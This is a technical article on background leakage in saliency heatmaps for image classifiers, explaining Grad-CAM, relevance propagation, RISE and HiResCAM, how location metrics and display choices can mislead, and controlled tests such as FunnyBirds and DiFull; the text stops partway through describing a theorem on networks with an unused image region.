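# Background leakage in saliency heatmaps, and whether difference heatmaps remove it

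## What a saliency heatmap is and what background leakage means

A saliency heatmap (many papers call it a "saliency map") is an array of scores over the locations of an image, usually drawn as colours on top of it. Each score estimates how much that location mattered to a model's output. The model is usually an image classifier, which assigns a picture to one of a fixed list of classes such as "horse" or "car". Engineers and researchers use heatmaps to check what a classifier responds to. In a heatmap for "horse", a good part of the brightness often lies outside the horse, although most people expect the horse to be the bright part.

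*Unmasking Clever Hans predictors and assessing what machines really learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019) describes a well-known case involving classifiers trained on PASCAL VOC 2007, a public collection of 9,963 labelled photographs. One classifier correctly labelled a photograph of a horse and rider "horse", but its heatmap was brightest in the lower left corner, on a small tag naming the picture's source. Such tags appear on about a fifth of the collection's horse photographs and are distinctive of that class, and the classifier had learned the correlation. The heatmap was therefore misleading as a guide to where the horse stood, but useful for understanding how the classifier worked. When the researchers cut the tag out of horse photographs, the decision for "horse" weakened significantly, and when they added a tag to a picture of a Ferrari, the answer changed from "car"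 to "horse".

The argument depends mostly on those edits. Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026) found in *Feature salience* that several popular heatmap methods highlight a watermark even when the mark carried no information about the class during training, and even when the training images contained no watermarks. A bright corner is therefore a reason to test the model, but only the test can show that the model uses the corner.

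### From pixels to probabilities

The tag-reading classifier was a Fisher vector model, an older design that condenses statistics about small image patches into one long list of numbers. Most work on heatmaps concerns convolutional neural networks.

A colour image enters the network as a grid of pixels with three numbers each. The first layer slides a set of filters across the grid. A filter is a small block of weights, and at every position the network multiplies the pixel values under the block by those weights and adds up the results. The total is high where the patch resembles the filter's pattern. An operation called ReLU then sets negative totals to zero. The resulting values are called activations, and the grid of activations from one filter is a feature map. Filters in the next layer run over these feature maps, and after many layers a single cell can respond to something as complex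 as a mane or a wheel. The grids also become coarser. In VGG, a widely used network, the last convolutional layer has 14 by 14 cells for an image of 224 by 224 pixels.

The network still has to turn these maps into one score per class. The simplest arrangement is the one that Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (2015), in *Learning Deep Features for Discriminative Localization*, use: add up each feature map over all its cells, multiply each total by a weight that belongs to the class, and sum. Writing $A^k_{ij}$ for the activation of feature map $k$ at cell $(i,j)$ and $w^c_k$ for the weight that connects this map to class $c$, the score is

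$$y^c = \sum_k w^c_k \sum_{i,j} A^k_{ij}.$$

This raw score is the logit of class $c$. A last step, softmax, turns all the logits into probabilities that sum to one:

$$p^c = \frac{\exp(y^c)}{\sum_d \exp(y^d)}.$$

Suppose the logits are 5 for "horse", 3 for "cow" and 0 for "car". Softmax converts these to probabilities of about 0.876, 0.118 and 0.006. Adding ten to all three logits would not change these probabilities, because softmax depends only on the differences between logits.

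A heatmap can explain either the logit or the probability, and the choice matters because a class's probability can rise merely because the scores of other classes fall. For this reason, Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, preferred the logit when they generated images to show what a network has learned about a class. Wang and Wang (2022), in *Why Not Other Classes?*, complain that later work often confuses the two quantities. Classifiers in the PyTorch library usually come without the softmax step, so a method designed to explain a probability may explain a logit instead. A heatmap computed from the logit of one class alone is called a single-class heatmap, and that class is its target class.

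### Four ways of making a heatmap

**The input gradient.** Simonyan and colleagues asked how much the target logit would change if a pixel changed slightly. For a linear model the answer is just the pixel's weight. A deep network is far from linear, but close to a given image a linear function approximates it, and the weights of that function are the derivatives of the logit with respect to the pixels. One backward pass through the network yields all of them. Each pixel $(i,j)$ has three colour values $I_{ijq}$, and the heatmap keeps the largest derivative in absolute size:

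$$M_{ij} = \max_q \left| \frac{\partial y^c}{\partial I_{ijq}} \right|.$$

The derivative measures how sensitive the logit is to each pixel, so a high value on a patch of sky means that a small change there would move the logit. It doesn't mean that the sky contributed to the logit the image received. Simonyan and colleagues, though, thought one could expect the bright pixels to coincide with the object.

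**Relevance propagation.** The method behind the horse example tries to divide up the score itself. Bach, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*, start from the output and pass it back layer by layer until it reaches the pixels. If $R_j$ is the relevance that unit $j$ has received, and $z_{ij}$ is the contribution of the lower unit $i$ to the activation of $j$, then the lower unit receives

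$$R_i = \sum_j \frac{z_{ij}}{\sum_{i'} z_{i'j}} R_j.$$

If a unit has relevance 6 and its two inputs contributed 2 and 1, it passes 4 to the first input and 2 to the second. The total stays the same at each step, so the pixel scores add up to the model's output. Several variants of the rule define a contribution differently, and one suits Fisher vector models.

**Class activation maps.** Zhou and colleagues noticed that the formula for the logit contains a heatmap. Exchanging the two sums turns the logit into a sum over locations, to which cell $(i,j)$ contributes $\sum_k w^c_k A^k_{ij}$. These contributions, enlarged to the size of the image, are the class activation map, or CAM. The method requires the network to end in exactly this pooling step and a single layer of weights.

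Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, removed that restriction. Where a network has no single weight linking a feature map to a class, they compute one from gradients. They take the derivative of the target logit with respect to every cell of feature map $k$ and average over the $Z$ cells:

$$\alpha^c_k = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i,j} \frac{\partial y^c}{\partial A^k_{ij}}.$$

The result is the channel weight, the number by which the method multiplies the whole feature map. The heatmap is the weighted sum of the maps, with negative values set to zero:

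$$L^c_{ij} = \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_k \alpha^c_k A^k_{ij}\Big).$$

In Zhou and colleagues' network, the derivative equals $w^c_k$ at every cell, so its average does too, and Grad-CAM gives the same map as CAM apart from the ReLU. Selvaraju and colleagues use the ReLU to remove negative values because cells with those values probably belong to other classes in the image. They report that without the ReLU, the heatmap sometimes highlighted more than the target class.

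Suppose one feature map responds to manes and has a channel weight of 2 for "horse", while another responds to wheels and has a weight of −1. A cell on the horse's neck with activations 3 and 0 scores 6. A cell on a parked cart with activations 0 and 4 scores −4, which the ReLU turns into 0. If long grass also weakly activates the mane map, at 0.5, the grass scores 1 in the "horse" heatmap. The formula alone does not show whether the rest of the network used that activation.

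**Random masking.** The three approaches above need access to the inside of the model. Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018), in *RISE*, use only its outputs. They black out random parts of the image, run the classifier on each masked copy, and record the probability of the target class. A pixel's score is the average probability over the copies in which that pixel remained visible. With $N$ masks $M_n$, whose values run from 0 (hidden) to 1 (visible), and $f$ for the classifier's output on the target class, the estimate for pixel $\lambda$ is

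$$S(\lambda) \approx \frac{1}{\mathbb{E}[M]\, N} \sum_{n=1}^{N} f(I \odot M_n)\, M_n(\lambda),$$

where $\odot$ multiplies image and mask pixel by pixel and $\mathbb{E}[M]$ is the average visibility of a pixel. Masks that switch each pixel on or off independently would be too numerous to sample well, and tiny changes of that sort can upset a classifier. Petsiuk and colleagues therefore draw coarse masks on a small grid and enlarge them smoothly, which also makes the heatmap smooth.

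### Three meanings of background leakage

Background leakage is heatmap score that falls outside the object named by the target class, whatever its cause. "Background" here includes other objects as well as scenery. Lapuschkin and colleagues also examined a neural network trained for the same task as the tag-reading classifier, and its heatmap highlighted both the horse and the rider. For the target class "horse", the score on the rider is leakage too.

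The definition is deliberately neutral about causes, because at least three quite different things can produce the same bright patch.

One cause of background leakage is an error in the heatmap method. The method may highlight an unused region, a part of the image that cannot affect the model's output. In *CAM-Based Methods Can See through Walls*, Taimeskhanov, Sicre and Garreau (2024) built a network with such a region by cutting the connections from the lower part of its feature maps. Most CAM-type methods still assigned positive scores there, wrongly indicating that the region contributed to the output.

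The patch may also be a shared response, which appears in the same place whichever class is the target. Grass might raise the logits of "horse", "cow" and "sheep" by the same amount. A bright patch on the grass then correctly shows that the grass raised the "horse" logit, but the grass did not help "horse" win against "cow". Wang and Wang point out that features important for one class can be equally important for others, and that a single-class heatmap doesn't show this. In their example, the Grad-CAM heatmaps for two similar seabirds both cover the bird, but their argument doesn't depend on the shared features being in the foreground.

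Finally, the model may really rely on the patch. This is context use. Examples include the source tag and the "daisy" classifier in *UNBOX* (2026), which responds more to background vegetation than to the flower. In these cases the heatmap is right, and any fix should be to the model or its training data.

More than one of these causes can affect the same patch. If grass adds 3 to the "horse" logit and 2 to the "cow" logit, then 2 of the 3 points are common to both classes and the third is evidence for "horse" over "cow". The heatmap method may also add its own error, and the colours show only the total.

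### Faithfulness and plausibility

Whether leakage counts as a fault depends on what the heatmap is for. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) separates two standards that researchers had often conflated. Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation reflects the process that produced the model's output, and plausibility is how convincing people find the explanation. For heatmaps, *Rethinking Saliency Maps* (Elisha, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) describes faithfulness as highlighting features that really influence the prediction rather than artefacts of the method. A heatmap's plausibility depends mostly on whether the bright area is where a person would have looked.

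The horse photograph shows that a heatmap can be faithful without being plausible. For the Fisher vector classifier, a heatmap centred on the tag is implausible but largely faithful, judging by what happened when the researchers removed and added tags. If another method highlighted the horse and rider for the same classifier, most viewers would prefer that heatmap, but it would hide the model's main piece of evidence. For the neural network, highlighting the horse could well be faithful and highlighting the tag would probably be an error, because cutting out the tag left the network's decision virtually unchanged. Nobody could tell from the heatmap alone which classifier relied on the tag, which is why Jacovi and Goldberg want human judgement kept out of tests of faithfulness. They also regard faithfulness as a matter of degree, since any explanation simpler than the model loses something.

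A model can use an object's surroundings to recognise it, but people naturally assume that a well-trained model uses the object itself, which is partly why plausible heatmaps are still tempting. Li, Bai and colleagues (2020) state this assumption openly in *Quantitative Evaluations on Saliency Methods*, where they score heatmaps by location. Petsiuk and colleagues give the counterexample of a car on a road. If the road helped the model answer "car", a heatmap that marks the road is right, but a comparison with the car's outline will penalise it. *GLIMPSE* (2025) describes a similar case, in which a model that answers questions about pictures reached a correct answer from the surface and lines of a sports court, while people attended to the players. In *Right for the Wrong Reasons?*, Dembinsky, Lucieri and Dengel (2026) warn of the opposite failure, in which developers train a model to produce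 heatmaps that agree with human annotations while it still relies on a shortcut.

A saliency score is always faithful or unfaithful to a particular output. If the "horse" and "cow" logits both respond to grass, the score on the grass may be faithful to the "horse" logit and still mislead a reader who wants to know why the model chose "horse" over "cow".

A difference heatmap is computed by subtracting something from the target, such as the logit of a rival class, a second heatmap or a set of reference images. It therefore addresses the question that Elisha and colleagues phrase as "Why Husky and not Shih-tzu?", while a single-class heatmap addresses only "Why Husky?". If both sides of the subtraction give the background the same score, that score should cancel. It remains open how much of the leakage in real heatmaps is shared in this way, and whether the subtraction also removes background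 that the model actually uses.

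## How heatmaps are judged against object locations

Testing whether subtraction reduces background leakage requires comparing heatmaps, most commonly by eye. Papers on new methods usually show a few photographs with the heatmaps of several methods side by side, and the authors prefer the heatmap whose colour is on the object.

Kim, Seo and colleagues (2019) call this preference visual coherence in *Why are Saliency Maps Noisy?* First, the scores should fall on discriminative features, such as the object of interest, and not on the background. Second, they should highlight similar features in different images of the same class. Kim and colleagues used the first criterion to compare seven older methods with RectGrad, their gradient method that discards weak signals at every layer. They compared the heatmaps side by side and concluded that RectGrad left almost no noise on the background.

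This criterion makes sense only if the background matters little to the model, and Kim and colleagues had some evidence that this is so. They took a small network trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of tiny photographs in ten classes, and outlined the object in 100 images that the network classified correctly. They then erased activations inside the network, a few at a time, and found that erasing those on the object reduced the target class's lead over the highest-scoring other class more than erasing those on the background did. However, this is an average over 100 images, and the side-by-side figure came from a much larger network trained on other photographs, so the result doesn't show that a bright patch of background in any particular heatmap is a mistake.

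Wang and Wang are more suspicious of judging heatmaps by eye. They warn that people tend to judge by resemblance, so they may take a match between heatmap and picture as a sign of a good explanation, even if the classifier responded to something else, such as a person in the corner.

### How display choices change the picture

The way researchers turn scores into colours can decide which method looks better.

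Rescaling is probably the easiest of these choices to overlook. A common procedure stretches each heatmap so that its lowest score becomes 0 and its highest becomes 1. Nishankar, Pathirana and colleagues (2026), in *Does Explainability Transfer?*, for example, apply it to every heatmap in a benchmark of 13 methods. In symbols,

$$\hat M_{ij} = \frac{M_{ij} - \min M}{\max M - \min M}.$$

Suppose a photograph shows a horse in the middle of a field, and a method produces one heatmap for "horse" and another for "car", each on a grid of three by three cells:

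$$M^{\text{horse}} = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 0.1 & 0.1 \\ 0.1 & 4.0 & 0.2 \\ 0.1 & 0.2 & 0.2 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad M^{\text{car}} = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 0.1 & 0.1 \\ 0.1 & 0.1 & 0.2 \\ 0.1 & 0.2 & 0.2 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The eight background cells have the same scores in both grids. Only the middle cell, which contains the horse, differs. After rescaling, the grids become

$$\hat M^{\text{horse}} = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 0.025 & 0.025 \\ 0.025 & 1 & 0.05 \\ 0.025 & 0.05 & 0.05 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad \hat M^{\text{car}} = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 0.5 & 0.5 \\ 0.5 & 0.5 & 1 \\ 0.5 & 1 & 1 \end{pmatrix}.$$

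The background field has identical raw scores in the "horse" and "car" heatmaps. Its strongest cells, which score 0.2, appear at only 5% of full brightness in the "horse" heatmap but at full brightness in the "car" heatmap. A viewer would wrongly conclude that the "car" heatmap shows a strong response to the field and the "horse" heatmap shows almost none. Using one colour scale for both heatmaps would prevent this mistake.

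Rescaling also makes it harder to tell positive scores from negative ones. If the scores run from −2 to 2, a cell with a score of 0 becomes 0.5 and looks moderately important. Setting negative scores to zero first, as Grad-CAM does, avoids this but hides evidence against the class. Wang and Wang skip that step to see the regions that favour other classes. Nishankar and colleagues take absolute values before rescaling, so a cell at −2 looks as bright as a cell at 2.

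A few very high scores can make the rest of a heatmap look dark, so Kim and colleagues clip the scores at the 0.5th and 99.5th percentiles. In part of their comparison, they also show only the top 5% of scores in the older methods' heatmaps. A threshold would remove faint background from almost any heatmap, so this step gives the older methods an advantage similar to the one RectGrad gets from its sparse heatmaps.

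Smoothing can have an even larger effect. Rao, Böhle and Schiele (2022), in *Towards Better Understanding Attribution Methods*, tried it on integrated gradients, a method that adds up gradients along a path from a blank image to the real one. Its heatmaps are normally speckled, but a wide blur made them better than Grad-CAM's for locating the right picture in a grid of four, with no change to the network or the gradients. The blur averages neighbouring positive and negative scores, so many of them cancel. Smoothing did not systematically improve a related method, which multiplies each pixel by its gradient, in networks with batch normalisation, a common type of layer that recentres and rescales activations.

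Grad-CAM heatmaps are smooth because they are enlarged from a coarse grid. In ResNet-50, a widely used network, the last feature maps have only 7 by 7 cells, so each cell covers 32 by 32 pixels of a 224-pixel image. Enlarging the grid turns each cell into a blurred patch that easily extends past the edge of a small object. When Li and colleagues pasted objects into scenes, Grad-CAM's coarse edges on ResNet-50 gave score to pixels outside the objects, while VGG's 14 by 14 grid produced a tighter fit.

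Finally, authors choose which images to print. Rao and colleagues sorted each method's heatmaps by location score and averaged them in groups, from the top 2% to the bottom 2%. Every method did poorly on some images, so an author could make any method look good or bad by choosing examples. *Explaining AI-Image Detection* (2026), a paper on heatmaps for detectors of AI-made pictures, points out that a reader who sees only a few examples cannot tell an informative heatmap from one that tends to mark the same place in every image.

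### How people read heatmaps

Some researchers have asked a panel of participants to judge heatmaps instead of relying on their own visual judgment. What such a study can establish depends on the question participants are asked.

In *MorphoSHAP* (2026), 43 people saw four heatmaps of the same photograph and picked the "clearest and most accurate explanation". The instructions were to favour heatmaps that marked the relevant pixels without being too broad. They had only the photograph and the heatmaps, so they could judge relevance only by their own idea of the object. *On the Explainability of Vision-Language Models in Art History* (2026), a study of paintings, made this standard explicit. Participants first marked the regions they considered relevant to a label such as "Virgin Mary", then ranked seven heatmaps by how well they matched those marks. This is a sound way to measure plausibility,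 which was the study's purpose, but it would penalise a faithful heatmap if the model recognised the Virgin by the angels around her.

Asking people about trust doesn't show whether a heatmap represents the network accurately. In *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps* (2026), 65 graduate students rated gradient heatmaps from three differently trained networks on whether each gave enough information to understand the decision and whether it made them trust the classification. A tidy heatmap could earn high ratings on both questions even if it misrepresented the network. Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth (2023) observe in *FunnyBirds* that people cannot directly judge whether an explanation of a complex network is correct.

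In a more demanding task, described in *Disentangling Hallucinations* (2026), 200 participants saw heatmaps for images with at least two objects and had to identify the target without knowing the text prompt behind each heatmap. If a heatmap highlighted both objects, participants would have to guess, so this task can expose a shared response that a simple preference vote might miss. The experiment in *See What I Mean?* (2025) tests how colour schemes affect people's confidence, effort and performance. It covers three heatmap methods, and each participant saw heatmaps from one method in three colour schemes.

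### Three ways to measure location

Most comparisons on large image collections use a calculation instead of a person's judgment. They require images in which someone has already marked the objects, either with a rectangular box or with a mask that follows the outline.

Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2016), in *Top-down Neural Attention by Excitation Backprop*, introduced the pointing game. For each class present in an image, they compute the heatmap for that class and find its highest point. If this point lies on any marked object of the class, they count a hit, and otherwise a miss. The accuracy for a class is

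$$\text{Acc} = \frac{\#\text{hits}}{\#\text{hits} + \#\text{misses}},$$

and the final result is the average over classes. The researchers supply the class label themselves, so the test doesn't depend on whether the classifier gets the image right. They also widen each marked object by a margin of 15 pixels, to be fair to methods with coarse grids.

The pointing game ignores everything except one point. A second measure uses the whole heatmap and asks what share of the positive score falls on the object. With $O$ for the object's pixels and $M^+_p$ for the positive score at pixel $p$,

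$$\text{Share} = \frac{\sum_{p \in O} M^+_p}{\sum_{p} M^+_p}.$$

Nishankar and colleagues call this measure the energy-based pointing game, and *Extremal Contours* (2025) calls it relevance mass accuracy. A medical imaging paper, *On the notion of missingness for path attribution explainability methods* (2025), reports its complement, the share of total score outside the mask. This share is the most direct measure of background leakage as defined here.

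The third approach applies a threshold and measures overlap. Li and colleagues keep the pixels whose score exceeds a fraction $\theta$ of the maximum, usually half, and calculate how much of this bright region lies on the object:

$$H_\theta = \{p : M_p > \theta \max M\}, \qquad \text{IoSR} = \frac{|O \cap H_\theta|}{|H_\theta|}.$$

Intersection over union is a stricter version that divides by the area of $O \cup H_\theta$ instead, so it also penalises heatmaps that cover only part of the object.

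A heatmap can score well on one of these measures and worse on another. In the "horse" grid above, the highest point is on the horse, which counts as a hit. The middle cell is also the only one above half the maximum, so the IoSR is a perfect 1. Yet the share is $4/(4+1) = 0.8$, because a fifth of the score lies on the field. Li and colleagues found a similar difference with real heatmaps. RISE, the random masking method, did well in the pointing game but had the lowest IoSR of the methods they compared. Its peak was usually on the object, but its heatmaps also had diffuse scores across the background.

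Evaluators who use a threshold must also choose its value. In a test that drew a box around the bright region, Zhang and colleagues tuned the threshold separately for each method. Input gradients did best with a threshold of five times the heatmap's average score, and class activation maps did best with a threshold equal to the average. A single threshold for all methods would have favoured some of them.

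None of these measures shows whether the heatmap depends on the target class. If an image contains one large object, a method that marks it for every class will score well. *READ* (2026), a paper on video classifiers, therefore compares heatmaps for different classes in addition to reporting all three kinds of location measure. The correlation between heatmaps for different classes was 0.70 to 0.77 for Layer-CAM, a relative of Grad-CAM, and was below 0.06 for the paper's own method.

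### Centre bias and generous boxes

Photographers tend to put their subject in the middle, so a method can score well without using the model. Zhang and colleagues measured this by always pointing at the centre of the image, which scored 69.5% on the 4,952 test images of PASCAL VOC07 and 27.7% on about 40,000 images from COCO, a collection with 80 kinds of object and many crowded scenes. The COCO test was also harder because it used object outlines, while the VOC07 test used boxes, whose corners usually contain background.

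Pointing at the centre of the image scores 69.5% on VOC07, close to the scores of some heatmap methods. Input gradients from a VGG network scored 76.0%, only 6.5 points higher, and relevance propagation scored 68.1% on one network, slightly lower. Zhang and colleagues therefore also report results on a difficult subset, in which the target class covers less than a quarter of the image and at least one other class is present. On this subset, pointing at the centre scores 42.6% for VOC07 and 19.4% for COCO.

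Large bounding boxes inflate results by counting background points as hits. Nishankar and colleagues tested eight networks on 1,000 photographs from ImageNet-S, which has exact object outlines. When they replaced each outline with the smallest box around it, the boxes covered 59% of the image on average, and a random point scored a hit about 61% of the time. They then measured the share of each heatmap's score that fell inside the exact outline for six of their methods.

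| Method and network | Highest point inside box | Share of score inside outline |
|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM, ResNet-50 | 0.98 | 0.58 |
| Grad-CAM, Swin-B | 1.00 | 0.51 |
| Grad-CAM, MaxViT-S | 1.00 | 0.60 |
| Grad-CAM, EfficientViT-B2 | 0.55 | 0.27 |
| VarGrad, ResNet-50 | 0.98 | 0.58 |
| Input gradient, ResNet-50 | 0.82 | 0.44 |
| Random heatmap | 0.61 | 0.18 |

VarGrad measures how much the gradient varies when noise is added to the image. Swin-B, MaxViT-S and EfficientViT-B2 are newer networks that use attention, which lets distant parts of an image exchange information. Grad-CAM got perfect scores on Swin-B and MaxViT-S even though 40% to 49% of the heatmap score fell outside the object, and no method on any network put more than 60% inside. Leakage on this scale is therefore normal, but it has more than one cause. Some comes from coarse grids, and some comes from taking absolute values,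 which counts evidence against the class as evidence for it.

### Why the object need not be the right answer

The central objection to all these measures is that people annotated the object's location rather than what the model used. *SVD-Fusion CAM* (2026) therefore calls the annotations a proxy. A location measure can give a low score to a faithful heatmap, as with the car on a road, and a high score to an unfaithful one that covers the object.

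Li and colleagues agree that a poor score is ambiguous, because either the heatmap method or the classifier may have failed. But they argue that a good score does show that the classifier recognises the object and that the method can find the discriminative part. That seems too generous. Always choosing the centre of the image scores 69.5% on VOC07 without using a classifier, and a method that traced prominent objects would do better. A high location score is good evidence of faithfulness only if there is independent reason to believe that the model used the object.

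### Tests in which the answer is known

Several groups have built images or networks that supply those grounds. The simplest approach is to make the background useless for the task. *How to Evaluate and Refine your CAM* (2026) places six kinds of geometric shape over crowded pages from the *Where's Waldo?* books. The pages carry no information about the shape, and the test pages differ from the training pages, so the paper counts any heatmap score on the background as an error.

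Li and colleagues pasted objects into scenes and trained a network to name the scene instead of the object. The same kinds of object appeared in every kind of scene, so the objects did not help the network identify the scene. They then checked how often the area under a pasted object scored higher than the same area of the scene without it. Random heatmaps would do this half the time. On ResNet-50 the rate was 0.5% for input gradients and 9.0% for Grad-CAM, and on VGG it was 0.6% and 19.6%. The two methods had performed about equally well on an earlier, smaller dataset of the same type, so the ranking may not hold for other images.

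Both tests can count a correct background score as an error, because a network may react to a useless background even though it has no reason to rely on it. Clark and colleagues are concerned instead that a method that merely highlights conspicuous things will look accurate if the informative structure also stands out visually, as an artificial lesion in a medical scan often does. They want benchmarks in which the informative features blend into their surroundings.

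Hesse and colleagues avoid the first weakness by measuring which parts of an image affect the network's output. Their FunnyBirds dataset contains 50,500 computer-generated images of 50 invented bird species. Each species has its own combination of beak, eyes, feet, tail and wings, and random objects fill the background. The researchers can re-render any image with one part or object missing and measure how far the target logit falls. The training images also included birds with missing parts, so the network has been trained on similar images. If the logit falls by less than 5%, the missing item counts as unimportant.

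This gives separate scores for the network and the heatmap. Background independence is the proportion of background objects that are unimportant to the network, and it involves no heatmap. The other score, distractibility, concerns unimportant items that the heatmap marks as important. If $U_n$ is the set of unimportant items in image $n$ and $P_n$ is the set that the heatmap marks, then over $N$ images

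$$D = 1 - \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} \frac{|P_n \cap U_n|}{|U_n|}.$$

If six items are unimportant and the heatmap marks two of them, the score for that image is about 0.67. A higher score is better, despite the metric's name.

Hesse and colleagues tested 24 combinations of network and explanation method. Most methods found the important areas fairly well but were poor at showing how important each one was. Taking absolute values of integrated gradients made the heatmaps worse at separating classes, perhaps because negative scores help to identify regions that belong to other classes. ProtoPNet, a network that explains its answers using image patches that resemble training examples, often highlighted the background, and 26.3% of its patches touched no part of the bird. B-cos, a network designed to be easier to explain, shows why separate scores are useful. Its explanations were better than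 those of other methods on the same underlying architecture, but the network itself depended slightly more on background objects. The test's main limitation is that it removes items one at a time. If either of two objects is enough to support an answer, removing only one may make it look unimportant.

The grid pointing game, or GridPG, combines several real photographs of different classes into one image. Only one photograph shows the target class, and a heatmap's score is the share of its total positive value that falls inside that photograph. In a grid of four, a uniform heatmap scores 0.25. Rao and colleagues used photographs that the network had classified with at least 99% confidence, and produced 2,000 heatmaps for each method. Gradient methods applied to the input pixels did badly, with positive values almost as likely to fall outside the correct photograph as inside it. Integrated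 gradients did about as well as Grad-CAM when applied to the last convolutional layer, where Grad-CAM normally operates. Much of Grad-CAM's apparent advantage therefore came from explaining only the last part of the network.

Score in the wrong photograph of a grid isn't necessarily an error. The network pools evidence from the whole grid, so if two of the photographs show different breeds of dog, fur in one can raise the logit for the other. Rao and colleagues therefore designed DiFull ("fully disconnected"), in which they run each photograph through the convolutional layers separately and give each its own final classifier. The other three photographs can't affect a given classifier's output, so any score on them is false, as it is for the unused regions in the masked network of Taimeskhanov and colleagues. To make the test harder, Rao and colleagues put the same class in two opposite corners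 of the grid.

Input gradients and related methods were nearly perfect on DiFull, because the derivative of the logit with respect to a disconnected pixel is zero. Their poor GridPG results show that DiFull is easy to do well on, and it does not measure how a method distributes score within the target photograph. RISE did poorly because it credits a pixel in a disconnected photograph whenever that pixel is visible together with the object. *Better Understanding Differences in Attribution Methods via Systematic Evaluations* (Rao, Böhle and Schiele, 2023) later reported similar patterns across seven networks. It also tested relevance propagation, which located the correct photograph well at every layer. Rao, Böhle and Schiele suspect that this result is partly due to the measure, because it counts only positive scores and the version of relevance propagation they used favours positive contributions.

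Grad-CAM did worse on DiFull than on GridPG. It highlighted both photographs of the repeated class, although only one was connected to the logit. This happened because Grad-CAM weights each channel by its gradient averaged over the whole grid. The connected photograph makes the average positive, and Grad-CAM then multiplies the entire feature map by it, including the part that covers the disconnected one. Rao and colleagues found that Layer-CAM, which doesn't average the gradients, avoided the error.

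## How class activation maps highlight regions the model does not use

Grad-CAM's use of one weight per channel, which caused its errors on DiFull, can also produce misleading heatmaps in unmodified networks. If the later layers treat parts of a feature map differently, one weight cannot be right for all of them, and cells that those layers ignore can receive a high score.

### One weight for a whole feature map

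The smallest example needs one feature map with two cells. The top cell has an activation of 1 and the bottom cell has an activation of 3. Suppose the next layer takes twice the top activation as the target logit and ignores the bottom one:

$$y = 2A_{\text{top}} + 0 \cdot A_{\text{bottom}} = 2.$$

The derivatives of the logit are 2 for the top cell and 0 for the bottom cell. Grad-CAM averages them to get a channel weight of 1, then multiplies the activations, 1 and 3, by that weight to get scores of 1 and 3. The bottom cell is therefore brighter in the heatmap, even though it has no effect on the logit. If its activation rose from 3 to 30, its score would also rise to 30, but the logit would stay at 2. Subtracting a rival class's logit that also does not depend on the bottom cell would remove the bottom cell's score only if the two logits had the same average derivative.

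Averaging can also hide evidence. If the logit were $2A_{\text{top}} - 4A_{\text{bottom}}$, the derivatives would be 2 and −4, and their average would be −1. Grad-CAM would give the cells −1 and −3, and its ReLU would set both to zero, leaving the heatmap blank even though the top cell added 2 to the logit.

*Use HiResCAM instead of Grad-CAM for faithful explanations of convolutional neural networks* (Draelos and Carin, 2020) describes how Grad-CAM averages gradients over each feature map, which removes any difference in how the later layers weight individual cells. Whatever those layers do, each feature map therefore enters the heatmap with its own pattern of high and low values, or with that pattern inverted if the channel weight is negative.

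### Weighting each cell separately

Their alternative, HiResCAM, skips the averaging. It multiplies each activation by its own derivative and then adds up the feature maps:

$$H^c_{ij} = \sum_k \frac{\partial y^c}{\partial A^k_{ij}}\, A^k_{ij}.$$

In the two-cell example this gives 2 and 0, which is exactly what each cell contributed to the logit.

Draelos and Carin prove that the result is this good for one family of networks, those in which the last convolutional layer feeds directly into a single fully connected layer. Such a layer has a separate weight for every cell of every feature map, so the logit is

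$$y^c = \sum_{k,i,j} w^c_{kij} A^k_{ij} + b^c,$$

where $b^c$ is a constant that doesn't depend on the image. The derivative with respect to $A^k_{ij}$ is simply $w^c_{kij}$. The HiResCAM score of a cell is therefore the part of the sum that belongs to that cell, and all the scores together add up to the logit minus the constant. If the network has several fully connected layers, the formula still produces a heatmap but the guarantee lapses.

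To test how much the averaging matters in practice, Draelos and Carin gave two standard networks, ResNet-34 and DenseNet-121, an ending of this kind and trained them on PASCAL VOC 2012, a later edition of the photograph collection with 20 classes. They measured the distance between each heatmap and the cells' true contributions. For Grad-CAM on the ResNet variant, the average distance ranged from 0.63 for sofas to 3.03 for airplanes. HiResCAM's distance was zero for every class, as the proof guarantees, because the true contributions and the HiResCAM scores come from the same formula. Grad-CAM's distances are informative because they show that its heatmaps differ from the true contributions even when no part of the network has been disabled.

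Grad-CAM can hide regions that the network used as well as highlight regions that it did not use. In one photograph, Grad-CAM marked only the plant for "potted plant", while HiResCAM showed that other parts of the image had also raised the logit. Grad-CAM's heatmap was tidier because it left out this context. Grad-CAM made the opposite error in chest CT scans. For two lung abnormalities, HiResCAM highlighted the lungs, but Grad-CAM highlighted the heart and the body wall, which suggested that the network had relied on the wrong organ. These are selected examples, so they show that such errors happen but not how often.

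People tend to prefer Grad-CAM's heatmaps, even though they show what the network computed less accurately. Draelos and Carin showed 42 paid online workers pairs of heatmaps for the same image and class, 250 pairs in all, without naming the methods. The workers more often judged Grad-CAM's highlight to be bigger for 16 of the 20 classes, and more focused on the named object for 18. Grad-CAM's heatmaps also overlapped more with the object's outline. Their average intersection over union was 31.8% on the ResNet variant and 29.4% on the DenseNet variant, compared with 29.1% and 28.9% for the more accurate method.

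Draelos and Carin conclude that overlap with an object should never be used to test a heatmap method, but can be used to test a model once a proof has shown that the heatmap is right. On this reading, HiResCAM's low overlap means that the two networks rely partly on background and neighbouring objects. This inference is weaker than it looks, because the proof applies to grid cells, while the object's outline is drawn in pixels. A cell outside the object can still carry evidence from it.

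### A network with an unused strip

Taimeskhanov and colleagues went further by building networks that could not use part of the image. They began with a theorem about a small untrained network with one convolutional layer, a pooling step that keeps the largest activation in each small block, and one linear layer. The weights are random, except that the linear layer's weights for the lower half of the feature maps are zero. The theorem states that, with more than 20 filters, a cell's expected Grad-CAM score has a positive lower bound that grows with the brightness of the image patch under the cell. This bound does not depend on whether the cell is in the connected or disconnected half.

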